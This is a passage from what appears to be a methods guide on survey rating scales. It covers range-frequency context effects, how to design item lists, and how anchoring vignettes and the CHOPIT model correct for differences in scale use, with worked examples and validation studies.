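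Only range-frequency theory fits both experiments. The evidence for it over inferred-distribution theory comes mainly from the two switches in the first experiment, because Birnbaum and Rouvere concede that a more flexible version of inferred-distribution theory might fit the second. A looser, related account also remains possible. In *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014) point out that people may rank an item among the items they assume exist as well as the ones they can see. Suppose you see three children from a class, 138, 140 and 155 cm tall. The 140 cm child is in the middle of the three. But if you know that heights usually follow a bell curve, you would guess that several unseen children are between 140 and 155 cm, and put that child about a third of the way up the class. An effect that seems to come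 from an item's position in the range could therefore come from its rank among seen and assumed items. Under both accounts, an extreme item changes the ratings of the others, which is the main point for someone designing a questionnaire.

### The comparisons people bring with them

A third of the people in the first salary experiment gave answers that the researchers had to analyze separately. Of these 104 people, 34 rated every salary as 1 and 14 rated every one as 7. Some of the first group commented that nobody could live on such pay, and some of the second thought all the salaries unbelievably high. Thirteen people preferred a salary in the middle of the list to the highest one, perhaps because they would not want to be the colleague whom everyone envied. (On the ladder, too, many people say they would rather not be at the top.)

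People given the same list can still make different comparisons. Among the 191 people who worked full time, those who earned more than $52,000 rated the listed salaries lower than the others did. Birnbaum and Rouvere used the formula to work backward from the ratings to the range that each income group seemed to have in mind. The range was about $27,000 to $58,000 for people earning under $40,000, and about $39,000 to $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. They advise caution with these figures, which depend on the shape they assumed for the distribution of salaries in people's minds.

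Brown and colleagues measured those mental comparisons directly. They asked 171 students how quickly a British university would have to return marked work to be faster than 90 out of 100 universities, then 80 out of 100, and so on down to 10. From the answers they worked out where each student believed their own university ranked. A tenth of the students thought the typical university took 40 days or more, and another tenth thought it took nine days or fewer. Students' satisfaction with the speed of their feedback depended on where they believed it ranked. Once the researchers took that into account, the number of days students actually waited made no detectable difference. The same was true of how interesting their lecturers were, but the result was less clear for how easily they could reach staff.

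A student who waits 15 days and thinks everyone else waits 40 will be content, while one who waits 10 days and thinks everyone else waits 7 will not. A national survey that ranks universities by satisfaction will therefore mix up a university's quality with its students' beliefs about other universities. Brown and colleagues recommend recording actual waiting times wherever possible, but there is no such record of how well a life is going.

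### Does the feeling change, or only the number?

When a list moves someone's rating from 3 to 6, the person may feel differently about the outcome, or may feel the same and use the numbers differently. If the feeling is the same, the effect is an error, and a researcher should remove it. But someone who finds out that their colleagues earn more may really be less happy with their pay, and removing the effect would then remove part of what the survey was meant to measure.

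The best evidence that context changes only the numbers people give comes from Mellers and Birnbaum (1983), in *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment*. They asked 160 undergraduates to rate the performance of imaginary students, most of them on the basis of two exam scores. Some saw a weak class, in which most totals were low, and others a strong class, in which most were high. The same pair of scores got a higher rating in the weak class. The classes also seemed to change how people combined the exams. Doing well on one exam raised ratings most for students who had done badly on the other in the weak class, but for those who had done well on the other in the strong class.

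Mellers and Birnbaum estimated what each exam score was worth to the raters and got virtually identical values in both groups. A simple sum of the two scores fitted the ratings in both groups. The groups differed only in how they turned an overall impression into a number from 1 to 9, and they differed as range-frequency theory predicts.

An earlier experiment in Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, points the same way. People judged how dark patterns of dots were, and changing which patterns were in the set shifted their ratings in fixed categories and their free estimates, where they could choose any number, in a similar way. Birnbaum and Rouvere's summary of the paper's later experiments reports that people who judged the difference between two items put the pairs in the same order whatever the set. For example, if the set has many patterns between A and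 B but few between C and D, the crowding pushes the ratings of A and B apart, so A and B look more different than C and D. When people are asked directly which pair differs more, the crowding doesn't affect their answer.

Comparisons across different kinds of thing were an exception. When people compared the darkness of a pattern with the size of a circle, they seemed to judge each relative to others of its kind and then compare the two positions. The set of patterns and circles therefore affected their judgments before they chose any numbers. Ratings of life outcomes may often involve such comparisons, since an illness, a pay rise and a quarrel with a brother have no common unit.

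Several findings on the other side suggest that the effect goes deeper than the choice of a number:

- Brown and colleagues found that comparisons also predicted whether students intended to complain, which is closer to behavior than a satisfaction rating is, though it is still only something people say they would do.
- Drinks and pictures of birds seem less good after very good ones. Zellner, Rohm and colleagues, in *Compared to what?*, found that this contrast was much weaker when they told people that the earlier items belonged to a different category. If people simply wanted to spread their answers along the scale, a label should have had less influence, although they might also keep a separate scale for each category.
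- People misremember numbers depending on how densely others were packed around them, according to *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* A shift in memory can't come from the rating scale alone.

The exam experiment is the most careful of these studies, but its participants had nothing at stake. They were judging a stranger's marks, so they probably had little feeling about them that a list could change. The list probably affects both how people use the numbers and how they feel, with number use dominating when they rate hypothetical items on a page and feeling playing a larger part when they compare their lives with those of colleagues or neighbors, or with their own past.

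Parducci takes the ratings as a measure of pleasure, which leads him to the rather strange advice that people should give up rare and wonderful experiences, because these stretch the range and spoil ordinary days. People don't seem to agree. Smith and colleagues describe a 1975 study by Philip Brickman in which people had an imaginary $120 to spend over 24 days. Most chose to spend little on most days so that they could splurge on a few, and nobody chose the opposite. Yet when other people judged whole budgets, they were more satisfied with steady spending and a few lean days. Adding up someone's ratings of separate outcomes can therefore favor a package that they would not choose.

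### Ratings of health

Health economists often ask people to rate states of ill health on a line drawn like a thermometer, from the worst imaginable health at 0 to the best imaginable at 100, and some have used these ratings to work out how much good a treatment does. Han Bleichrodt and Magnus Johannesson reported in 1997 that a state's rating depended on how many better and worse states were in the same task, an effect health economists call context bias.

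The fixed ends of the thermometer don't prevent frequency effects, because they hold only R steady. Suppose chronic back pain is worth 60. Rated alongside items worth 0, 75, 85 and 100, it ranks second from the bottom, and with w at 0.5 its rating is 0.425. Alongside items worth 0, 15, 30 and 100, it ranks second from the top, and its rating is 0.675. A cure that restores perfect health then gains 0.575 on the first list and 0.325 on the second. The cure looks nearly twice as valuable when the other conditions are mostly mild as when they are mostly severe.

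Researchers can instead ask how many years of life people would give up to be rid of the condition. This avoids the rating scale but adds complications, such as how people feel about dying early.

### Building the list

Researchers who want to compare people's answers should have everyone rate the same set of items. Asking each person about a single item doesn't make their answers comparable, because people then judge it against other items they think of themselves. Birnbaum asked separate groups to rate how large a number was, and those given 9 rated it as larger than those given 221 rated theirs. Presumably 9 made people think of single digits and 221 made them think of hundreds. Questionnaires that choose the next item based on earlier answers cause a similar problem, because they give each person a different set.

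The items should be evenly spaced by how good or bad people find them. In the set 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100, R and F are both 0.4 for the item at 40, so J is 0.4 whatever w is. R and F are equal for every item in the set, so the rank effect disappears.

This is hard to do exactly, because a researcher needs to know the values in order to space them, and the ratings are meant to measure those values. Mellers and Birnbaum warn that researchers often add extreme items and fillers in the belief that these make a scale even, when they may not. A pilot study can give rough values and show where the list is crowded. But the same list can be even for one person and lopsided for another. Suppose two people rate the same five outcomes, which are worth 0, 40, 50, 60 and 100 to the first person and 0, 10, 20, 40 and 100 to the second. The first will give the outcome worth 40 to them a rating of 0.325, and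 the second will give theirs 0.575, just as if they had seen different lists.

The list should include the extremes from the start, and respondents should see them before they rate anything. In the second salary experiment, four practice trials included the lowest and highest salaries. Someone who first sees the worst item halfway through will have rated the earlier ones against a narrower range. In a repeated survey, adding an extreme item in the second year can move all the old ratings even if nobody has changed their mind. When the extremes are each person's own best and worst outcomes, they will differ between people, but the researcher can still fix them before the rating begins.

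The scale also needs enough steps. Parducci and Douglas Wedell found in 1986 that the effect of rank shrinks as the number of categories grows, and increases with the number of different items. Raters can easily spread nine items evenly over three categories, but they cannot spread five items evenly over a hundred. In a computer simulation, *The effect of number of rating scale categories*, agreement between raters improved up to seven steps and hardly at all beyond that, even with 100. Seven steps may therefore be enough for agreement but still leave a larger rank effect than a finer scale would. Smith and colleagues found a large rank effect even with eleven steps.

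When feasible, the best check is to give random halves of the sample two lists with the same extremes but different items in between. The gap between an item's two ratings, divided by the gap between its two ranks, gives the weight on rank. In the first example, an outcome worth 40 was rated 0.325 on one list and 0.575 on the other, a gap of 0.25. Its rank, F, differed by 0.5, so the weight on rank is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Subtracting the rank part from either rating (0.325 − 0.125 = 0.2) and dividing by the remaining weight of 0.5 gives 0.4, the outcome's true position. This works only for group averages, because each person sees only one list, and it is a correction only if the list changed the numbers people gave and not their feelings.

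## Writing and scoring anchoring vignettes

Giving everyone the same items to rate controls what they compare each item with, but it doesn't show whether one person's 7 means the same as another's. To find that out, a researcher needs everyone to rate something that is at the same level for all of them. If two people rate it differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale.

King and colleagues use *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of fictional people that respondents rate, to compare ratings from different people. A character's situation is the same no matter who reads about her, so if Omar gives her an 8 and Ruth gives her a 6, an 8 from Omar probably means about the same as a 6 from Ruth.

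Anchoring vignettes were proposed partly as an alternative to Cantril's approach, in which people define their own endpoints. To do that, they have to think of the most extreme cases they know, such as their most liberal and most conservative friends, and a scale that depends on two extreme cases is often unreliable. People also know different extremes, so someone with only moderate friends will have a much narrower scale than someone who knows a revolutionary.

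Political scientists had used common reference points before anchoring vignettes. In 1977 John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey used voters' ratings of the candidates to correct the same voters' ratings of their own politics, assuming that a candidate's real position is the same for everyone. But candidates try to look different to different voters, and some succeed. Vignettes avoid this problem because their characters are fictional and the researcher decides what respondents learn about them.

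### Five people without clean water

One of the sets that King and colleagues wrote is about political efficacy, meaning how much say a person has in what the government does. All five characters lack clean drinking water. In order from the most say to the least, they are:

1. Alison, who is backing an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the water. So many people nearby feel as she does that the candidate is going to win.
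2. Imelda, who is collecting signatures with her neighbors for a petition. They will give it to every party before the election.
3. Jane, whose government has put an industrial plan ahead of clean water. An opposition party has promised to help, but she thinks there is no point in voting for it because the government is sure to win.
4. Toshiro, whose local leaders could fix the problem but have said that industry matters more at the moment.
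5. Moses, who can't vote and believes that nobody in the government cares, so he "suffers in silence."

After each description, respondents rate how much say that person has "in getting the government to address issues" that interest them, choosing between no say at all, little say, some say, a lot of say and unlimited say. They answer the same question about themselves on the same scale.

All the characters have the same problem and differ only in what they can do about it, so respondents can't rate Moses lower than Alison just because his water is worse. The vignettes cover only influence through elections and organized politics. A researcher who also wants to measure influence through personal connections, such as a cousin in the ministry, would need a separate question with its own vignettes.

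Concrete details can still mislead. When King and colleagues were preparing health questions, they considered describing someone who can run 20 kilometers. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would even consider running that far must be odd or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

### What researchers have to assume

The correction depends on two assumptions, which King and colleagues define as follows:

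- *Response consistency*: each person uses the answer categories for a question in the same way when rating themselves as when rating the people in the vignettes. Different people can use the categories differently, and one person can use them differently for another question.
- *Vignette equivalence*: all respondents perceive the level described in a given vignette in the same way and on the same single dimension, apart from random error.

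Response consistency fails if, for example, people who feel inferior set a higher standard for "a lot of say" when rating themselves than when rating a stranger. Vignette equivalence fails if one group thinks a vignette is about influence through elections and another thinks it is about personal connections. People must understand the situation of a vignette character such as Moses in the same way, but they can still disagree about whether he has "no say at all" or "little say."

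A self-anchored ladder makes response consistency harder to achieve, because the top is the best possible life "for you." When Omar rates a character called Maria, he may reasonably take the top to be the best life possible for her. Suppose Maria stands at 60 on the master scale, and her worst and best possible lives are at 0 and 100. Omar will then give her a 6, but on his own ladder, which runs from 20 to 70, she would be at 8. Because he used a different ladder for Maria, his rating of her shows nothing about how he rates himself. Researchers who use vignettes with the Cantril ladder should therefore tell respondents whose best and worst lives to use. It also helps to encourage respondents, as King and colleagues advise for vignettes in general, to think of the character as someone like themselves in every way that the vignette doesn't mention.

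The correction can be useful even if the assumptions don't hold exactly. *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses* (King, 2007) treats a self-rating as the true level plus a bias, Ds, from the person's scale use. Vignette ratings provide an estimate of bias, Dv. Subtracting Dv from the self-rating leaves the true level plus Ds − Dv. If Omar rates himself one step too high and vignette characters 0.6 of a step too high, the correction reduces his error from 1 step to 0.4.

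King's conclusion that the correction will almost never make bias worse, since the same person produces both biases, seems too confident. The correction does harm whenever a person's bias in rating the vignettes (Dv) has the opposite sign to their bias in rating themselves (Ds) or is more than twice as large. If Omar is generous to himself by one step and harsh on strangers by half a step, correcting his answer raises the error from 1 step to 1.5. And if everyone rated themselves the same way but differed in how kindly they judged other people, the vignettes would introduce a bias where there was none.

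### Scoring a rating by its place among the vignettes

The simplest correction ignores the numbers people give and uses only the order. Let y be a person's rating of themselves, and let z₁, z₂, ... z_J be their ratings of J vignettes, from the character with the lowest level to the one with the highest. The score C is:

- 1 if y < z₁
- 2 if y = z₁
- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂
- 4 if y = z₂
- and so on, up to 2J + 1 if y > z_J

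A person can be level with one of the J vignettes or in one of the J + 1 gaps below, between and above them, so there are 2J + 1 possible scores, or seven with three vignettes.

Take two people who rate themselves and the same three characters from 0 to 10:

| | Lowest vignette | Middle vignette | Highest vignette | Self | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Person B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

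A ranks between the middle and highest characters, and B ranks above all three. B ranks higher despite giving the lower self-rating because B is a much stricter rater, who gives only a 4 to the character A gives an 8.

This requires only the two assumptions, but C shows only the order. Anyone better off than the highest character scores 7, as B does, whether the gap is small or large. The scores aren't evenly spaced either, so averaging C has the same problem as averaging answers on an uneven ladder. Every respondent also has to rate every vignette.

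### Ties and characters in the wrong order

People often give two characters the same rating, or rate them in the opposite order to the one the researcher intended. King and Wand (2006), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed ways to score such answers and to choose vignettes that produce fewer of them. They find every line of the definition that is true of a person's answers and record the range from the lowest to the highest score those lines give.

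With two vignettes, there are 13 ways to arrange the three ratings. Five have the vignettes in the right order, and each of these gives a single score. The other eight appear below on a 0 to 10 scale, where Moses should be rated lower than Alison.

| Moses | Alison | Self | True of this person | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 | Below Moses | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Level with Moses and with Alison | 2 to 4 |
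| 4 | 4 | 6 | Above Alison | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | Below Moses | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Below Moses, level with Alison | 1 to 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | Below Moses, above Alison | 1 to 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | Level with Moses, above Alison | 2 to 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | Above Alison | 5 |

A tie or a wrong order does not affect C when the person's own rating is below or above those of both characters. It does when the self-rating equals one of the characters' ratings or falls between them. In the sixth row, C could be anything from 1 to 5, so the vignettes provide no information about that person.

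Respondents often give vignettes tied ratings or rate them out of the intended order. *anchors*, a 2011 guide by Wand, King and Lau to software for scoring vignettes, analyzes 3,500 people's ratings of how free six characters are to criticize their government. There were only five answer categories, so every respondent had to put at least two characters in the same one. Respondents arranged the six in 615 different ways, and the most common, used by 233 people, was to give all six the same rating. Only 773 people used at least two categories and never contradicted the intended order.

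Much of the trouble came from two pairs of characters. The researchers thought Kay, who often attacks the government in newspapers and sees little risk in it, was freer than Michael, who knows that people frown on criticism but speaks his mind anyway. Of the respondents, 24% agreed, 32% thought Michael was freer, and the rest rated them the same. The researchers also thought Connie, who keeps quiet in public because a friend was arrested, was freer than Vito, who shares his opinions only with family and close friends and knows several men whom officials have taken away, but more respondents thought the reverse. Perhaps they gave more weight to having someone to talk to than to the danger.

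Swapping both pairs to match the majority requires no new interviews and raises the number of people without a misordering from 773 to 1,246, but that is still only about a third of the sample. The minority still disagrees with the new order. If people disagree about Kay and Michael because they have different ideas of what freedom is, the two vignettes don't measure one dimension, and reordering them won't fix that.

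Once some people have a range instead of a single score, a researcher has to decide how to count them in a comparison of groups. Wand and colleagues describe four options:

- Leave these people out. This is safe only if they are no different from everyone else, which is unlikely if, say, people with less schooling give more ties.
- Divide each person equally among the scores in their range, so that someone with a range of 2 to 4 counts as a third of a person at each. King and colleagues did this in 2004. King's slides of 2007 call it "wrong, but simple."
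- Use a statistical model to predict how likely each score is for someone of that age, sex, education and so on, and divide the person accordingly. Suppose that people like her have a 10% chance of a 2, a 20% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4. A sixth of her then goes to 2, a third to 3 and half to 4.
- Put each of these people wherever they make the scores bunch together most. This is a worst case, which shows how little the vignettes might be separating people.

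The statistical model uses more information than an equal split, but it needs characteristics that actually predict the scores. The choice matters less when fewer people have ranges. Wand and colleagues compared East Asia with Oceania in all four ways. With six vignettes the four graphs looked quite different, but with only Kay, Bob and Sonny they were nearly the same, except for the worst case. (Bob writes to newspapers under a false name, and Sonny never mentions politics even at home.)

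### Choosing which vignettes to keep

It may seem odd that three vignettes could be better than six. Each extra vignette adds two possible scores, but it also creates more chances for ties and reversals. To compare sets, King and Wand use *entropy*, a measure of how evenly people spread over the possible scores:

H = −Σ p_j ln(p_j)

Here p_j is the share of people with score j. H is 0 if everyone has the same score, and reaches its maximum, ln(2J + 1), if every score is equally common. For each set of vignettes, the researcher places people with ranges so that H is as low as possible, which prevents ties from making a set look good. The researcher then prefers the set with the highest resulting H.

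The table shows some of the results for Michael, Kay, Bob and Sonny:

| Vignettes | People with a range (of 3,500) | Worst-case entropy | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,013 | 1.90 | 2.20 |
| Kay, Bob, Sonny | 532 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| Michael, Kay, Bob | 774 | 1.52 | 1.95 |
| Bob, Sonny | 425 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Bob | 0 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Michael is so similar to Kay that adding him to Kay, Bob and Sonny nearly doubles the number of people with ranges and hardly improves the spread. Michael, Kay and Bob together do barely better than Bob and Sonny alone, because two of the three are near the free end and nobody is near the other end. Using all six characters creates almost twice as many ranges as using only Michael, Kay, Bob and Sonny.

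A researcher has to compare every combination of vignettes instead of dropping the weakest vignette one at a time. In these data, the best set of three is Kay, Bob and Sonny, but the best pair is Michael and Vito. There is no exact rule for how many to keep. Wand and colleagues advise against a larger set if a smaller one has higher worst-case entropy, and leave the rest to judgment and further research.

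### From ranks to distances

C ignores how far apart the ratings are. If people space the steps evenly and make no random errors, two vignettes are enough to recover distances as well. King and colleagues use this simplified case to explain their statistical model. They set the lower character's true level to 0 and the higher character's to 1, and a person's corrected level is then:

μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

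This is the formula for range normalization, except that two characters whom everyone has rated replace the person's own worst and best.

Ruth and Omar show what the replacement does. Her ladder runs from 0 to 100 and his from 20 to 70, so when both stand at 60, she answers 6 and he answers 8. They also rate two characters who stand at 40 and 60. Ruth rates them 4 and 6, and Omar rates them 4 and 8. Her corrected level is (6 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 1 and his is (8 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 1, which are equal, as they should be. If Omar then falls to 55, he answers 7, and his corrected level is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75. That is below Ruth's, although his raw answer is still above hers.

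Real ratings contain errors, and this formula magnifies them. If Ruth had carelessly given the higher character a 5, her corrected level would have risen from 1 to 2. The full statistical model includes random error and uses every respondent's answers to estimate how each group uses the scale.

### The statistical model

The model is called CHOPIT, for compound hierarchical ordered probit. An ordered probit is a standard model for answers in ordered categories. It divides a continuous scale into those categories at cut points, or *thresholds*, that are the same for everyone. In CHOPIT the thresholds can differ between people.

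Person i has a true level μᵢ, which depends on characteristics Xᵢ such as age, schooling and country:

μᵢ = Xᵢβ + ηᵢ

The coefficients β show how much each characteristic matters, and ηᵢ is whatever the characteristics miss. People perceive their own level with some random error:

Y*ᵢ ~ N(μᵢ, 1)

They then pick category k if their perceived level falls between the thresholds on either side of it:

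yᵢ = k if τᵢᵏ⁻¹ < Y*ᵢ < τᵢᵏ

The thresholds depend on characteristics Vᵢ, which can be the same ones as in Xᵢ:

τᵢ¹ = γ¹Vᵢ

τᵢᵏ = τᵢᵏ⁻¹ + exp(γᵏVᵢ) for the later thresholds

The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order. The coefficients γ describe how scale use varies between groups. If γ¹ for women is positive, a woman's first threshold is higher than a comparable man's, so she needs a higher level to answer above the bottom category.

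Vignette ratings follow the same pattern. Character j has a level θⱼ, respondents perceive it with random error, and they choose a category with the same thresholds as they use for themselves:

Z*ᵢⱼ ~ N(θⱼ, σ²)

zᵢⱼ = k if τᵢᵏ⁻¹ ≤ Z*ᵢⱼ < τᵢᵏ

In these equations, θⱼ has no subscript i because vignette equivalence assumes that Moses has the same level for everyone. The same γ appears in the self-ratings and the vignette ratings because of response consistency.

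If Mexicans tend to choose lower categories for themselves than Chinese people do, self-ratings alone can't show whether Mexicans have less say or stricter standards, because lowering everyone's level by 1 and raising all their thresholds by 1 produce the same answers. (The exponential technically allows a computer to separate the two, but King and colleagues call the result dubious.) The vignette characters' levels, however, are the same in both countries, so if Mexicans also rate the characters lower, their thresholds must be higher. The vignette ratings therefore determine γ, and the remaining difference in self-ratings determines β.

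The scale for μ has no natural zero or unit. The model fixes them by leaving the constant out of Xᵢβ and setting the variance of people's perceptions of themselves to 1. One vignette is enough in principle. Estimating ηᵢ takes at least two self-rating questions about the same thing, so researchers who have only one leave ηᵢ out.

Unlike C, CHOPIT doesn't require the people who rate themselves to rate the vignettes too. The researcher can use a random part of the sample to estimate how thresholds vary with age, schooling and country, then apply those estimates to everyone else. But the thresholds depend only on characteristics in the data, so Mina's brother, who thinks nobody should claim more than an 8, gets the same thresholds as other men of his age and education. C would correct for his habit, since he would presumably rate the people in the vignettes on the same shortened scale. CHOPIT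 corrects for it only to the extent that other people like him share it. That may be good enough for comparing groups, if personal quirks average out, but it is a poor basis for comparing him with his sister.

### How much say people have in China and Mexico

King and colleagues tried the vignettes about water in June 2002, in preliminary surveys for the World Health Organization. They interviewed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexicans did, even though Mexican voters had recently removed the long-ruling PRI in an election that observers judged free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China.

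An ordinary ordered probit that controlled for age, sex and education put China 0.670 above Mexico (standard error 0.082), a large gap on a scale where the random error has a standard deviation of 1. CHOPIT put China 0.364 below Mexico (standard error 0.090). The scores from C also reversed the order of the countries, and 40% of Chinese respondents scored 1, meaning they rated their own influence below that of Moses.

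The estimated thresholds explain the reversal. The line between "no say at all" and "little say" was 1.059 lower in China. Putting the published estimates into the model for a 40-year-old woman with six years of schooling gives the following:

| | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimated level of say | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Her threshold between "no say at all" and "little say" | 0.55 | −0.51 |
| Chance that she says she has no say at all | 53% | 27% |
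| Chance that she says Moses has no say at all | 46% | 8% |

The Chinese woman has less say but is half as likely to report having none. She also almost never says that Moses has none, although he can't vote. The correction uses her generous rating of Moses to reinterpret her answer about herself.

The model allowed the five characters to fall in any order, but its estimates put them in the order the researchers had intended, from 1.284 for Alison to 0.621 for Moses. This is some evidence that respondents understood the vignettes as intended. Correcting the scale left the effect of education unchanged at 0.020 per year.

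The change of sign is impressive, but it is only a weak test of the method, because King and colleagues had no independent measure of political efficacy. They judged the corrected result to be right because it agreed with what they already knew about the two countries. They had no similar basis for judging whether 0.364 is the right size for the gap. Some of the 40% who scored 1 may have been frank about themselves but thought it rude to say that a stranger has no influence at all. That would violate response consistency and make the corrected gap too large. Where an outside measure exists, researchers can check the correction against it, as King and colleagues did for eyesight with an eye chart.

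The vignettes could also have been better placed. All five lie within 0.66 of each other, which is less than the typical error in perceiving a vignette. The woman in the example is below Moses in both countries. King and colleagues say that new vignettes would be most useful at the extremes of the scale.

### Asking about the vignettes first

In 2004, King and colleagues recommended asking people to rate themselves before they rate the characters. The reason given in *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a list of frequently asked questions about the method, is that vignettes would influence the self-rating if they came first, and that the influence would depend on their order.

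A year later, *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (Hopkins and King, 2010) reversed this advice. In randomized experiments in a national telephone survey and an online survey, people who rated the vignettes first then defined the scale more similarly to one another. Hopkins and King regard this influence as a benefit, because respondents learn from the vignettes what the question means. Someone who has just read about Alison and Moses knows that "say in government" is about elections and petitions, and has seen examples of people with a lot of it and a little.

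Vignettes still have range and frequency effects, like any other list of items. These effects don't distort comparisons between people who saw the same characters, as long as the list affects them alike, but they make the average useless for comparison with a survey that had no vignettes. Researchers who want to compare their results with Gallup's, or with their own earlier surveys, should still ask for the self-rating first. Those who only want to compare their respondents with each other have good reason to put the vignettes first. If the budget allows, researchers can randomly assign half the sample to each order, and the difference between the halves shows how much the order matters.

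Hopkins and King also tested a shortcut that combines the two steps by having respondents compare themselves directly with the characters, but the answers were less consistent and less informative. King and colleagues had already tried asking respondents to pick the vignette closest to their own situation, and found that people struggled to keep all the descriptions in mind at once.

### A checklist for writing vignettes

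King and colleagues usually used five to seven vignettes per question. The World Health Organization's surveys, which covered much of the world's population, sometimes had as many as twelve, but a survey within one culture can use far fewer. Two or three provide much of the benefit if their levels are close to where respondents put themselves. The best approach is to pilot a larger number and see which ones the results depend on.

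Vignette characters should be spread evenly over the levels that respondents have, ideally with one a little below and one a little above each person. A character who runs 500 miles in a day adds nothing to a question about mobility, since everyone will rate themselves below him. Two nearly identical characters waste a question and create ties. Researchers who care most about one part of the scale, such as the levels of people who are doing badly, should put more vignettes there.

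Each vignette should describe one dimension in concrete terms and leave out everything else, because extra details such as age or occupation can make respondents apply a different standard. It should describe another person rather than ask respondents to imagine themselves in the situation ("Suppose you were paralyzed"). *Anchoring Vignettes* reports from experience that people in many cultures respond superstitiously or too optimistically when they imagine bad things happening to them, and that fewer of them answer at all.

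The vignettes should appear in random order. If they run from worst to best, people tend to put one in each category, which reveals little about how they would use the scale for themselves. Researchers can also mix two sets, such as one about mobility and one about pain, since each vignette has its own question.

The character in a vignette should be of the same sex as the respondent and have a name that suits the respondent's culture. A computer can change the names during an interview. Where that is too expensive, researchers can use names that suit either sex, such as Lee or Pat, or initials in some languages. Translators should check that a name doesn't suggest a particular class or ethnic group.

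Calculating C for everyone requires every respondent to rate every vignette, so four vignettes in a survey of 1,000 people add 4,000 answers. With CHOPIT, a researcher can ask each quarter of the sample about a different vignette, which adds 1,000 answers. This works only if the survey also records characteristics that predict how people use the scale. The researcher still needs all four vignettes in every language, though reusing vignettes from an earlier survey, such as the World Health Survey, can save some of the translation work.

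## Checking the correction: tests of vignettes, and questions with one right answer

King and colleagues had no outside measure to check their figures for China and Mexico against. A stricter test of the method has people rate something that can also be measured. If vignettes correct for differences in scale use, the corrected ratings should fit the measurements better than the raw ratings do.

### Drinking, health and memory

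Arthur van Soest and colleagues (2011), in *Validating the Use of Anchoring Vignettes for the Correction of Response Scale Differences in Subjective Questions*, ran this test on students' drinking in Ireland. The students rated their own drinking and that of characters in vignettes on the same subjective scale, and reported how much they drank. The correction brought the ratings of their own drinking closer to the reported amounts. This supports response consistency, since the students seem to have judged themselves and the characters by roughly the same standard. The reported amounts aren't an independent check, though, because a student who plays down their drinking in the rating may also undercount the drinks. Drinking is also easier to describe in a vignette than most things researchers ask about, because the number of drinks tells the reader most of what matters.

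Nabanita Datta Gupta, Nicolai Kristensen and Dario Pozzoli (2010), in *External Validation of the Use of Vignettes in Cross-Country Health Studies*, compared self-ratings and vignette ratings with objective measures of health and found that response consistency was not a safe assumption. When their model allowed people to use different scales for themselves and the characters, it fitted the data better and the ranking of countries by health changed significantly.

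Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their cognition and physical functioning. To test response consistency, they used objective measures to estimate the standards people used to rate themselves, and checked whether people rated the vignettes by the same standards. Their test of vignette equivalence needs no outside measure. It compares how far apart different groups place two characters, such as two people with different degrees of trouble walking, on the underlying scale that the model estimates. If people with more schooling are simply stricter, they will place both characters lower, but the same distance apart as everyone else does. If the distance varies with schooling, the groups disagree about the characters themselves.

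Tests rejected both assumptions for cognition and for physical functioning, but a weaker test that assumed less did not reject response consistency for cognition.

These failures don't show that correcting the ratings is worse than leaving them alone, but passing the test of vignette equivalence doesn't guarantee that the correction is right. If people with more schooling thought every character was worse off than other people did, by the same amount, the distances between vignettes would still match perfectly, and a researcher would mistake a difference in perception for a stricter standard.

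### Deaton's objection

The economist Angus Deaton raised that possibility in 2011, in a comment on a study of work disability. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) summarize his argument in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. People whose own lives are very different from a character's may be unable to fully imagine the character's situation, and some people have more empathy than others. Other critics add that respondents fill in whatever a vignette leaves out, perhaps with details from their own lives. One vignette describes a happily married woman of 40 who has a family income of about £31,400 and back pain that keeps her awake at night, but it doesn't mention whether she owns her home or has a job that lets her sit down.

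Deaton also pointed out that researchers can test response consistency by checking whether people give themselves the same rating as a character whose situation is the same as their own.

Benjamin and colleagues address the filled-in details in two ways. In their main survey, they told people to imagine the vignettes happening to them, with everything else in their lives unchanged. Gary King's guidance on vignettes advises against this. In a follow-up survey, they dropped the instruction and asked about other people's lives. The correlations between vignette ratings and people's ratings of their own well-being were nearly identical in the two surveys. They conclude that people fill in details to a similar extent whether or not anyone tells them to, but this doesn't show that filling in details is harmless.

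Daniel Benjamin gave the stronger reply at an online workshop in March 2026. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), he said that filling in details doesn't invalidate the method unless people ignore the vignette entirely. The formula for two vignettes shows how this can be true. Suppose Ruth, who answers on a scale from 0 to 100, stands at 60 on the master scale, and the two characters stand at 30 and 70. If she reads the vignettes as written, her corrected level is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75. If she instead fills in so much of her own life that she sees each character halfway between the description and herself, at 45 and 65, her corrected level is (60 − 45) / (65 − 45) = 0.75 again. Both characters have moved toward her by the same proportion, so the division cancels the change. If she ignored the descriptions, she would put both characters at 60 and the formula would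 divide by zero. Short of that, filling in reduces precision, because a careless answer changes the result more when she puts the characters closer together.

The same arithmetic doesn't correct for a lack of empathy. If Ruth underestimates hardship and sees both characters as 10 points better off than they are, at 40 and 80, her corrected level is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, which is too low. Nothing in her answers would reveal the mistake. Deaton's objection therefore remains strongest where groups differ in what they know about a kind of life, as rich and poor people do about poverty.

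### Do people agree on the order?

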